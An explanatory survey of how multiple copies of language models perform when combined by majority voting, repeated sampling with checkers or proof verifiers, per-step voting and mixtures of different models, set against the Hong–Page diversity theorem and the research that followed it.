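Voting can reduce accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), by Utkarsh Bahuguna, tested two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model that did little better than guessing. These percentages are shares of questions, so they don't imply a similar fall in total scores. On a question that a model gets right 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, while on one it gets right 60% of the time, voting can raise its accuracy by up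 to 40.

Choosing the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, would raise accuracy 14 to 17 points above that of a single copy. This estimate is somewhat too high because it uses the same answers to pick the number and to score it. But nothing Bahuguna tried, including the level of agreement among the copies and two measures of the model's uncertainty, could identify the questions on which voting would reduce accuracy.

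Copies of larger models can also agree on wrong answers. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding (2026) in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Students in a graduate course collected the audit's data without recording the exact model version, so the figure is approximate.

### Voting with agents

Evidence on more recent commercial models comes from agents, which take several steps before they answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, a Claude model and a Llama model. A majority vote over three runs added between 0 and 2 points, whereas this kind of voting, called self-consistency, typically adds 5 to 17 points when a model answers in one turn. The paper attributes the small gain to early wrong actions, which misdirect the rest of a run and tend to recur across runs.

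The small number of runs may be another reason. In the invented tests of the previous section, going from one copy to three never added more than 2.4 points, even where a vote among very many copies would have added 30. Three runs are too few to show that voting cannot help agents.

In the paper, agreement was more useful for deciding when to trust an answer. GPT-5, Claude and Llama each gave the same answer in all three runs on 54–62% of questions, and those answers were right 87–88% of the time, 6 to 14 points above each model's usual accuracy. A user who accepts only unanimous answers therefore gets no answer to roughly four questions in ten, and about one in eight of the answers they do get is wrong. Copies of the stronger models released since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 may share more or less of their error.

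### Making copies err differently

The easiest way to make copies differ is to raise the temperature. In their temperature experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Fortuna and Bertalanič also measured the effect on votes, with one run at each setting:

| Question set | Temperature | Error correlation | One copy right | Vote of 30 right | At least one of 30 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 0.2 | 0.92 | 11.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% |
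| GSM-Hard | 1.0 | 0.75 | 10.2% | 11.0% | 22.8% |
| MMLU-Hard | 0.2 | 0.98 | 54.5% | 53.2% | 55.5% |
| MMLU-Hard | 1.0 | 0.87 | 54.8% | 53.0% | 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.2 | 0.97 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.0 | 0.80 | 30.8% | 29.3% | 47.5% |

The higher temperature lowered the correlation on every set and raised coverage by 8 to 14 points, but votes were no more accurate. The extra variety was mostly in the wrong answers, so the most common answer usually stayed the same. A high temperature therefore helps when a verifier can pick out a correct attempt, but does little for a vote.

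Giving copies different inputs can change which answer is modal. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to listen to recordings of US city council meetings and classify each speaker as an official or a member of the public. They set the temperature to zero and varied what the model heard along with the speaker's voice:

- Five labelled example clips from a fixed collection gave 84.7% accuracy.
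- Clips of the four people who first spoke closest in time to the speaker, labelled with the model's own earlier guesses, gave 86.7%.
- The speakers immediately before and after, again with guessed labels, gave 85.2%.

A majority vote of the three versions was right for 87.7% of the 1,761 speakers, one percentage point above the best single version, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The vote corrected every error that only one version made, which accounted for 24% to 30% of each version's errors, but it failed whenever two versions were wrong about the same speaker. If the three had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, so shared errors eliminated most of the possible gain. The design probably added to the overlap, because the third version received labels that the second had produced.

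Designers can also vary the order of multiple-choice options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that copies had often agreed because they preferred the same position. When all copies see the options in the same order, this preference pushes them toward the same answer, and a vote cannot remove it.

Designers also give copies different personas, such as a cautious statistician and an engineer. None of these studies tested personas separately, so they don't show how much personas reduce shared error.

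### Repeated guesses by one person or one model

Psychologists call the benefit of averaging a person's own guesses the crowd within. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people to estimate the same quantities twice and found that the average was more accurate than either guess. They calculated that asking yourself again immediately helps about a tenth as much as asking another person, and that waiting three weeks raises this to about a third. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) improved on immediate repetition by telling people to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again.

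A second copy of a model cannot see the first copy's guess, so it cannot repeat it as a person might repeat their own. But the two copies have the same weights, and their errors are still very similar. On the Fermi problems, the correlation between the errors of two copies was between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the model. At those correlations, a second copy is worth between 3% and 18% of an independent estimate, which is close to Vul and Pashler's figure for a person's immediate second guess. The comparison is rough because they compared the second guess with one from another person, who would share some of the first person's misconceptions.

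Asking one copy for several estimates in a single reply differs from asking several copies separately, because each estimate can depend on the ones before it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested replies with five estimates and found that this did not uniformly reduce bias.

Averaging separate estimates helped some larger models considerably. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for thirty estimates each of eight quantities. These are some of their results, with errors as a percentage of the true value:

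| Quantity | Model | Typical error of one estimate | Error of the average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of blood donated per day | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| Units of blood donated per day | GPT-5 | 20.1% | 9.4% |
| Units of blood donated per day | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| Amazon's average share price in 2024, from earlier prices | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Cost of rebuilding the New York subway | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 420.6% | 403.1% |

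Gemini's estimates of blood donations fell on both sides of the true value, and their errors almost cancelled out. The errors in Claude's thirty estimates of the share price did not cancel at all, so all thirty estimates must have been too low.

For the median quantity, averaging reduced the error by 18% with GPT-5, by more than a third with Gemini and by only 2% with Claude. The first two reductions are much larger than the roughly 6% that Fortuna and Bertalanič found, but the choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Brenne and Meske first tried questions about historical dates and celebrities' ages, but dropped them because the models recalled or looked up the answers and gave nearly identical replies. A model's estimates were more likely to vary on the eight remaining questions.

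### Averaging forecasts

The usual measure of error for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. As with other estimates, the average of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes.

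Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured how much averaging forecasts helped GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, on nearly 1,600 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.152, and averaging ten lowered it by 6.6%. If averaging ten forecasts removes nine tenths of the variance, removing all of it would lower the score by about 7.3% in total. The same calculation implies that forecasts for one question typically varied by about 10 percentage points around their average.

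*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) found a smaller gain on 965 questions. For one of its models, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier score by 2.7%, from 0.1655 to 0.1610. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) argue that a second forecast from the same model adds much less than one from an equally good but less similar model. But they allowed at most three forecasts per model in a team of five, so they never tested five copies of one model.

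Some of the error that remains after averaging may come from a consistent bias, such as giving forecasts too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that corrects for this by using a fixed formula to push every forecast towards 0 or 1. The correction lowered the Brier score by 5.6%, from 0.1140 to 0.1076, without extra runs. That is nearly as much as Yuan and colleagues gained from ten runs. But when they applied the same type of correction to GPT-5.1, the score got 1.7% worse, so the correction doesn't help every system.

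Averaging forecasts also discards information in the reasoning behind them. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast several related events, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%. They then trained a small model to read all the forecasts and their reasoning, and to revise the forecasts together. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten forecasts of the same event. Without the written reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%.

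*AIA Forecaster* had a supervising model read ten forecasts from separate runs, identify where they disagreed, and search for evidence that could settle the disagreements. This lowered the Brier score from 0.1199 to 0.1125. The score fell only to 0.1168 when the supervisor read the same forecasts but could not search, and to 0.1191 when it picked the forecast it judged best.

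## Producing many attempts and checking them

A vote settles on the right answer only if the model gives that answer more often than any other. If a test can recognise a right answer, a single success among a thousand copies is enough. As before, let p_k be the probability that a copy answers question k correctly. All N copies get the question wrong with probability (1 − p_k)^N, so the expected coverage is

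Coverage = 1 − E[(1 − p_k)^N]

where E stands for the average over all questions. The invented test with 60 questions at 0.9 and 40 at 0.2 shows how far this departs from voting:

| Copies | Vote is right | At least one copy is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 79.5% |
| 5 | 61.8% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 60.4% | 96.6% |
| 101 | 60.0% | 100.0% |

The difference comes from the 40 hard questions, where every extra attempt has a fresh 20% chance of success.

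On real tests, coverage can keep rising for much longer, because some questions have a success rate of one in a hundred and others one in ten thousand. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3 divided by the success rate, which is 300 attempts at one in a hundred and 30,000 at one in ten thousand. Accuracy from voting levels off once the most common answer to each question is clear.

Fortuna and Bertalanič note that coverage cannot exceed the share of questions with p_k above zero, however many copies try. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, point out that a model which gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every question, so the practical ceiling depends on the number of attempts. They tried eight models from the Pythia family on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and none solved any problem in 10,000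 attempts at each. This suggests that p_k is below about 3 in 10,000 for each problem, but it could still be one in a million or zero.

### Repeated sampling in 2024

Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem with models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 repaired 15.9% with one attempt per fault and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43%. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model also cost less than one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repairing 29.6% for $10.80 in total, compared with 26.7% for $51.

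These figures count a fault as repaired if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. The same tests therefore both selected and scored the repair, so any wrong repair that passed them counted as a success. On 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues could check, the tests had the opposite flaw and rejected solutions listed as correct.

The mathematics problems had no such tests. On 128 problems from the MATH set, the coverage of Llama-3-8B rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answer by voting, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and with a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best method rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

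Some of that coverage may come from lucky guesses, since many of the answers are short numbers. Coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B's solutions that reached the right answer and found valid reasoning in more than 90% of them, but these were for easier school problems.

To estimate coverage for k attempts, researchers usually generate a larger number of attempts, N, and count how many are correct, c. The estimate for one question is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the N include at least one correct attempt. If two of ten attempts are correct, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

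### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose attempts at a question are right 10% of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts raises the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, but the probability that an accepted answer is right stays at 69%.

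The 69% is the chance that a single accepted answer, such as the first, is right. A vote among many accepted answers to the same question would do better, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. On a harder question, where attempts are right 1% of the time, the checker accepts about five wrong answers for every right one. If those wrong answers agree with each other, a vote also picks the wrong answer.

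When questions differ in difficulty, extra attempts can lower the accuracy of accepted answers. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 19% and the other half 1%, so that the average is still 10%. With one attempt at each question, 69% of the accepted answers are right. If copies keep trying until every question has an accepted answer, 82% of those answers are right on the easier half but only 17% on the harder half, or 50% overall. Accuracy falls because most of the extra attempts go to the harder questions, where an accepted answer is less likely to be right.

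In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming. They generated at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and ran the solutions that passed the original tests on a much larger set of tests. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

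Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some of them, solutions that passed the original tests were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. This qualifies the 2024 results on cheap models, which used the same tests to select and score solutions. The experiments cover short programs, human-written tests and older models, so the size of the effect may differ today. The same reasoning still applies to any checker that lets some errors through.

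Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. In the example where 69% of accepted answers are right, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong one is less than about 2.2 times the benefit of a right one. In their data, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computing, and it fell to zero when the harm was large enough.

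A better checker can make accepted answers more reliable when more attempts cannot. If the checker accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, accepted answers would be right 92% of the time. Requiring two checkers to agree, each with a 5% error rate, would raise this to 98% if their errors were independent, but only to 81% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Adding still more checkers may not solve this. *SoK* (2026), a study of infrastructure for trade between AI agents, proves that when each checker has error rate e and their errors have pairwise correlation ρ, the size of the panel alone cannot guarantee a majority error rate below ρe. Here ρe is 2.5%, an error rate at which 82% of accepted answers are right. Copies of one model are cheap to use as a panel, but their errors are likely to be correlated, and they may be lenient towards another copy's work.

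### Proof checkers

Mathematics allows a much stricter test when proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean. A program verifies that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. It rejects invalid proofs, so thousands of failed attempts waste only computation, and any increase in coverage means more proved theorems.

Chaudhuri, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran agents with Lean on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Their most capable agent resolved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it, resolved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest. Both agents can run in many copies, so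 comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the number of copies.

Costs of this kind can mislead because most searches fail. *h1* (2026), which compares a newer prover with both agents, averages the cost of successful searches only. If all 353 Erdős problems had cost the same to attempt, then counting failed searches, each success would have cost about 39 times as much as one search.

Teams of agents now use proof checkers on much longer pieces of research. In December 2026, Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. A class group measures how far unique factorisation into primes fails in an extended number system. The new theorem shows that, across the systems called imaginary quadratic fields, the part of the class group linked to the prime 5 has an average size of exactly 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims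 proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes how Cogentic, a system that coordinates several agents on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. According to DeepMind, Lean verified the main theorems without added axioms.

The result is strong evidence that a team of agents, a mathematician and a proof checker can solve such a problem together. Radar Digital reports no comparison with a single instance, so it doesn't show whether one instance with the same budget, guidance and access to Lean would have failed.

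A proof checker verifies the statement written in Lean, which may not be what a mathematician meant. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists this mismatch among the difficulties of formalising research and describes a system called Theo that tests new definitions by trying to prove simple facts about them. The danger grows with the number of attempts. If a mistaken definition makes a hard theorem trivial, one of a thousand copies will probably find the easy proof, and Lean will accept it.

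Formalising research in Lean is also a large task. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, which took about 27,000 lines. Both papers contained proofs found with AI help, and *LeanMarathon* argues that for such proofs the machine-checked version, rather than the prose, guarantees correctness.

### Choosing among attempts without a test

Most questions have no proof checker, so choosing between the attempts requires another method. The simplest is to take the most common answer. A judge model can instead read the attempts and pick one, or a model can read them all and solve the problem again, so that it can combine parts of different attempts.

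Yang, Li and colleagues compared these three methods with the audit of diverging reasoning described earlier. Their system splits each attempt into steps and merges matching steps into a tree, which forks wherever the attempts diverge. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of every branch, then picks a branch. In one problem about sharing pizza, the audit exposed a branch that mixed up two pizza sizes and another that counted a guest who wasn't in the question.

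Their results on GSM8K separate questions where most attempts were right from those where only a minority was. The token counts are averages over several question sets:

| Method | Chose correctly when the majority was right | Chose correctly when only a minority was right | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100% | 0% | None |
| Judge model | 89.6% | 6.7% | 1,762 |
| Reading all attempts and solving again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 2,046 |
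| Auditing the forks | 97.3% | 65.4% | 973 |

A method beats counting votes if it gains more on the questions the majority got wrong than it loses on those the majority got right. At these rates, solving again would beat counting only if the majority was right on fewer than 60% of the questions. The threshold is 39% for the judge and 96% for auditing. Auditing can improve on a vote that is already right most of the time, while the other two methods would usually make it worse.

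Across four ways of running the agents and four question sets, the auditor scored about 3.2 points above a majority vote, and the judge did no better than the vote. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples where right and wrong branches competed, which may explain part of its lead.

On AMC, a set of competition problems, the judge recovered 73% of the minority answers and the auditor 82%, a much smaller gap than on GSM8K. Most of the AMC percentages are elevenths or twelfths, which suggests that each group held only about a dozen questions. The gap may therefore be a single question. Auditing also added less for better models. On GSM8K, it beat the vote by 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

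Every method that chooses between attempts fails when none is right. Merging could in principle still succeed, by joining the correct first half of one attempt to the correct second half of another. The small models in this comparison were poor at merging, though the forecasting supervisor described earlier did benefit from reading ten forecasts, especially when it could search for new evidence. *SearchAuditor* (2026) applies a similar principle to copies that diagnose why a search agent failed. The model that reconciles their diagnoses is instructed to treat a majority only as evidence and to check each proposal against the record of the search.

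### Voting at every small step

On a very long task, every attempt may fail. If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, an attempt at a million steps has about a 1 in 10^434 chance of succeeding, so repeating the whole task is hopeless. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead had copies vote on every step.

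The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the reply had to give the next move and the position after it. The position in the winning reply was used in the prompt for the next step.

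Short, separate calls keep old mistakes out of the context. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model tracking a changing state in one long chain of reasoning had an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. In the puzzle, a wrong reply that loses the vote does not affect later steps.

Copies kept answering each step until one answer led every other by k votes. If each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

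p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per step, which gives a 35% chance of solving the full puzzle. A lead of three cuts the error rate to one in a billion and raises the chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

That required more than three million calls, but the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. The necessary lead k rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost of s steps is proportional to s × ln(s). Assigning more steps to each call would be far more expensive, because two copies rarely produce identical long sequences unless both are correct throughout. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, with an error rate of one in a thousand, making 10,000 moves per call would cost more than 10,000 times as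 much as making one move per call.

The system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and asked for another. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were rare, so removing them hardly changed average accuracy. The main benefit of the filter was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, there would have been one or two such steps in the whole puzzle, but without the strict filter there were many more.

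These double errors matter because the method works only if the right move is the most probable reply at every step. Suppose that at one step the model gives a certain wrong move 60% of the time and the right move otherwise. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the right move wins with probability 0.4³/(0.4³ + 0.6³), or 23%. Requiring a lead of six lowers this to 8%. Since every step must be right, the whole task can't succeed more often than that one step, however reliable the other million steps are.

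Meyerson and colleagues found that a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of sampling. They had earlier run the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found none that was wrong both times. That test would probably miss a fault that affects one step in 100,000, but the full puzzle would contain about ten such steps.

The puzzle is also unusually well suited to this method. The prompt supplied the strategy, every step had the same form, and identical moves were easy to count. A short program could solve it too, but the experiment tested reliable execution, so the model had no tools. Other work, such as a large software change, is harder to split into steps, and its answers rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues expect that broader uses will require making errors less alike, for example by rewording the prompt for each vote or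 assigning different models to different roles.

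## More copies of the best model or a mixture of models

Anyone with spare computing power can run more copies of the best model or replace some of those copies with weaker models that make different mistakes. The best-known argument for mixing comes from research on human groups. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page presented a theorem and a computer simulation, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". The theorem is directly relevant to AI because its high-ability group consists entirely of copies of one solver.

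### The Hong–Page theorem

The theorem concerns a problem with a finite number of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver is a fixed rule that starts from one solution and ends at the same one or another. Hong and Page assume the following:

- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, and exactly one solution is best.
- No solver ends at a worse solution than it started from, and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing.
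- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- From every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement. This is the diversity assumption.
- One solver has a higher average result than any other.
- Groups work as a relay, in which each member starts where the previous one stopped, until nobody can improve the solution further.
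- The pool contains unlimited copies of every solver.

One group is drawn at random from this pool of solvers. The other is the same size but consists of the best individuals from a much larger random draw. According to the theorem, the random group does better for some choice of group size and draw size.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Suppose there are six solvers and each roll picks one. A random group picked by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand rolls will include far more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the best fifty are all copies of it. Running the same solver again changes nothing, so the fifty copies fail whenever one would, which sometimes happens. The random group never gets stuck, because it contains every solver and one of them can always find an improvement.

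Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and three solvers:

| Value at the start | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Adding a solver to a group helps only if it can make progress where the others cannot. Solver 1 is the best, but it gets stuck at 0.5, and adding more copies of it doesn't change that. Solver 2 can move from 0.5 to 0.75, and Solver 1 can finish from there, so the two together always reach 1. Solver 3 is exactly as able as Solver 2 and also differs from Solver 1, but it gets stuck at 0.5 too, so adding it to Solver 1 doesn't help.

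Romaniega states that a group without Solver 1 cannot outperform Solver 1. The claim is wrong if performance means average value, since Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81. But they reach the best solution only when they start there, while Solver 1 also reaches it from 0.75.

Thompson's main objection is that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that a single solver sometimes fails, that copies of it add nothing, and that the full set of solvers never gets stuck, so the full set obviously does better. She also found that the theorem was false as published because it did not rule out ties, which let solvers move between solutions of equal value without making progress. In her counterexample, all three solvers together do no better than the best one alone.

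Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) summarise two replies to Thompson in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Page (2015) showed that the missing condition is easy to add, and Kuehn (2017) argued that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Even if Kuehn is right, the theorem still depends on its assumptions, and Thompson's sharpest criticism concerns one of them. Page had applied the theorem to hiring two hundred employees from thousands of applicants, but the theorem requires an employer who can clone each applicant and is willing to hire a staff of clones.

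### The simulation

Hong and Page's simulation uses groups of different solvers, not clones. Each landscape is a circle of 2,000 points with random values. A solver is a list of three step sizes, such as 12, 4 and 5. This one checks the point 12 ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Grim and colleagues reran the simulation with step sizes from 1 to 12, which allows 1,320 solvers. On 1,000 random landscapes, relay groups of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for groups of the nine best individual solvers. The random group did better on 97.6% of the landscapes.

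The nine best solvers are all different, but they tend to use the same few step sizes in different orders. In a run Thompson published with step sizes up to 20, the ten best solvers together used only 10 of the 20 sizes, while ten random solvers used 19.

Thompson attributed the random group's success to randomness, which is known to improve many algorithms. To test this, she built groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the typical random group. But that measure compares lists position by position, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat random groups. Daniel Singer, one of those colleagues, also defended diversity as the explanation in a separate 2019 article. The evidence supports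 their view that the random groups did well because they had more steps to try.

Whether the random group wins also depends on the landscape. On the original one, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so a solver that does well has mostly been lucky. In an earlier version of the paper, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, the correlation between a solver's scores on two such landscapes was only 0.16. Grim and colleagues made smoother landscapes by setting random values at wider intervals and joining them with straight lines. Setting a value at about every second point raised the correlation to 0.96. Beyond an average spacing of four points, the nine best individuals beat the random group, though only slightly (0.760 to 0.756 at a spacing of six). The random group regained its lead when the solvers could choose from more step sizes and the largest step was at least roughly three times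 the spacing.

Language models probably resemble the smoother case in one respect, since a model that does well on one mathematics test usually does well on another. But the strongest groups in the simulation were often mixed. In relays on the smoother landscapes, groups with seven or eight of the best individuals and one or two random solvers beat groups of only the best individuals. When all members searched at once and continued from the highest point any had found, groups with three or four of the best individuals were strongest.

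The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, in *Comments on "Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes"*, points out that these results are hard to apply because people facing a new problem do not know how rugged its landscape is. He also notes that adding even a weak member can never make a group worse in these models, because every solver recognises a better solution and keeps it.

### When the solvers really are copies

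Some of the objections are no longer convincing when the solvers are AI models, because anyone with enough computing power can run fifty copies of a model, while an employer cannot hire fifty copies of an applicant. Thompson herself contrasts people with algorithms, which can duplicate each other exactly, so that ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times.

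The assumption that copies achieve no more than one solver is much less realistic for language models. It is roughly right for copies with the same prompt at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, copies produce different attempts, and a copy that reads an earlier attempt may improve on it. Romaniega suggests two more realistic assumptions: a clone could continue where another left off, or a group of clones could divide the work. He asks whether it would be better to create one Terence Tao or a hundred to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's agents have since solved. Under the theorem, the other 99 would be useless.

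A small change to Romaniega's example shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose that each time a copy of Solver 1 starts from 0.5, it has a 10% chance of reaching 0.75. The probability that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the average result rises from 0.75 to about 0.97. Solver 2 would get past the same point in one attempt. More copies of the best solver can therefore replace a different solver, but they take more attempts and only help if the best solver has some chance of making progress.

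Romaniega also presents a counter-theorem in which ability trumps diversity. It keeps the form of the original theorem but replaces assumptions he considers unrealistic, including the use of clones. It may therefore be a better guide to human committees, but it is less relevant to groups of model copies, which are clones.

Hong and Page's theorem and simulation both describe a search in which every member can recognise an improvement, which corresponds to an AI system with a perfect verifier. They don't cover voting, where weak members can do harm by outvoting a strong one.

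### Mixture-of-agents and Self-MoA

In 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues introduced mixture-of-agents, in which several models answer a question and another model, the aggregator, reads their answers and writes a final one. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues tested whether the models need to be different. Their alternative, Self-MoA, gives the aggregator several answers from the best model alone.

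On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with a reference reply, and the score is the percentage of comparisons a model wins, adjusted for length. A mixture of six models scored 59.1, while Self-MoA, which combines six answers from the best model, scored 65.7. Both methods gave six answers to the same aggregator. The best model scored 53.1 on its own, so the mixture did beat its best member. But the six models averaged only 37, so the aggregator had much weaker answers to combine than in Self-MoA.

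Li and colleagues then used three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics. On each subject, six answers from that subject's specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. This comparison assumes that the user knows which model suits each question. When they pooled the three subjects and ran the system without this knowledge, the best mixture scored 60.0% and six answers from the best all-round model scored 59.7%.

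The choice of aggregator also mattered. In mathematics, the specialist scored 69.6% on its own. Having the general-knowledge model combine six of the specialist's answers lowered the score to 68.4%. When the specialist combined its own answers, it scored 69.8%, although it could read only three at a time.

Mixing two models did not beat using only one of them, even when the two were about equally accurate. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both scored about 66% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Six answers from Qwen gave 69.0%, three from each gave 70.7%, and six from Llama gave 71.3%. Across more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures, more accurate and more varied answers both improved the result, but a typical difference in accuracy had 1.4 to 3.2 times the effect of a typical difference in variety. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

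### Two diverse agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang and colleagues, who reported that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones, appear to contradict this. They used three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and gave some groups personas such as "expert mathematician" and "careful logician". These are the average accuracies of their votes over seven question sets:

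| Group | 2 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| One model, different personas | 67.5% | 72.7% |
| Different models, no personas | 68.1% | 73.7% |
| Different models and personas | 72.5% | 78.3% |

The two agents that matched sixteen copies differed in persona as well as in model. Without personas, two different models scored 68.1%, about three points below the sixteen copies. The single-model scores are also averages over the three models, so they always include the weakest one, while a group of two can leave it out. The comparison therefore shows that mixing beats using copies of one of these models picked at random, but not that it beats copies of the best one.

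Yang and colleagues publish separate results for each model on one of the seven sets, 126 questions in formal logic. Without personas, sixteen votes from the mixture scored 50.0%, against 44.4% for sixteen copies of the best model. The mixture's advantage disappeared when both had personas, with the mixture scoring 54.0% and the best model 54.8%, a difference of one question.

The table also shows that personas added about 1.5 points to the score of a vote among sixteen copies of a single model. The effect varied widely. In formal logic, personas raised Llama's score by 12 points and lowered Mistral's by one. With personas, a pair of GPT-5-mini copies went from 0% to 36%, but guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the 0% probably reflects answers in the wrong format.

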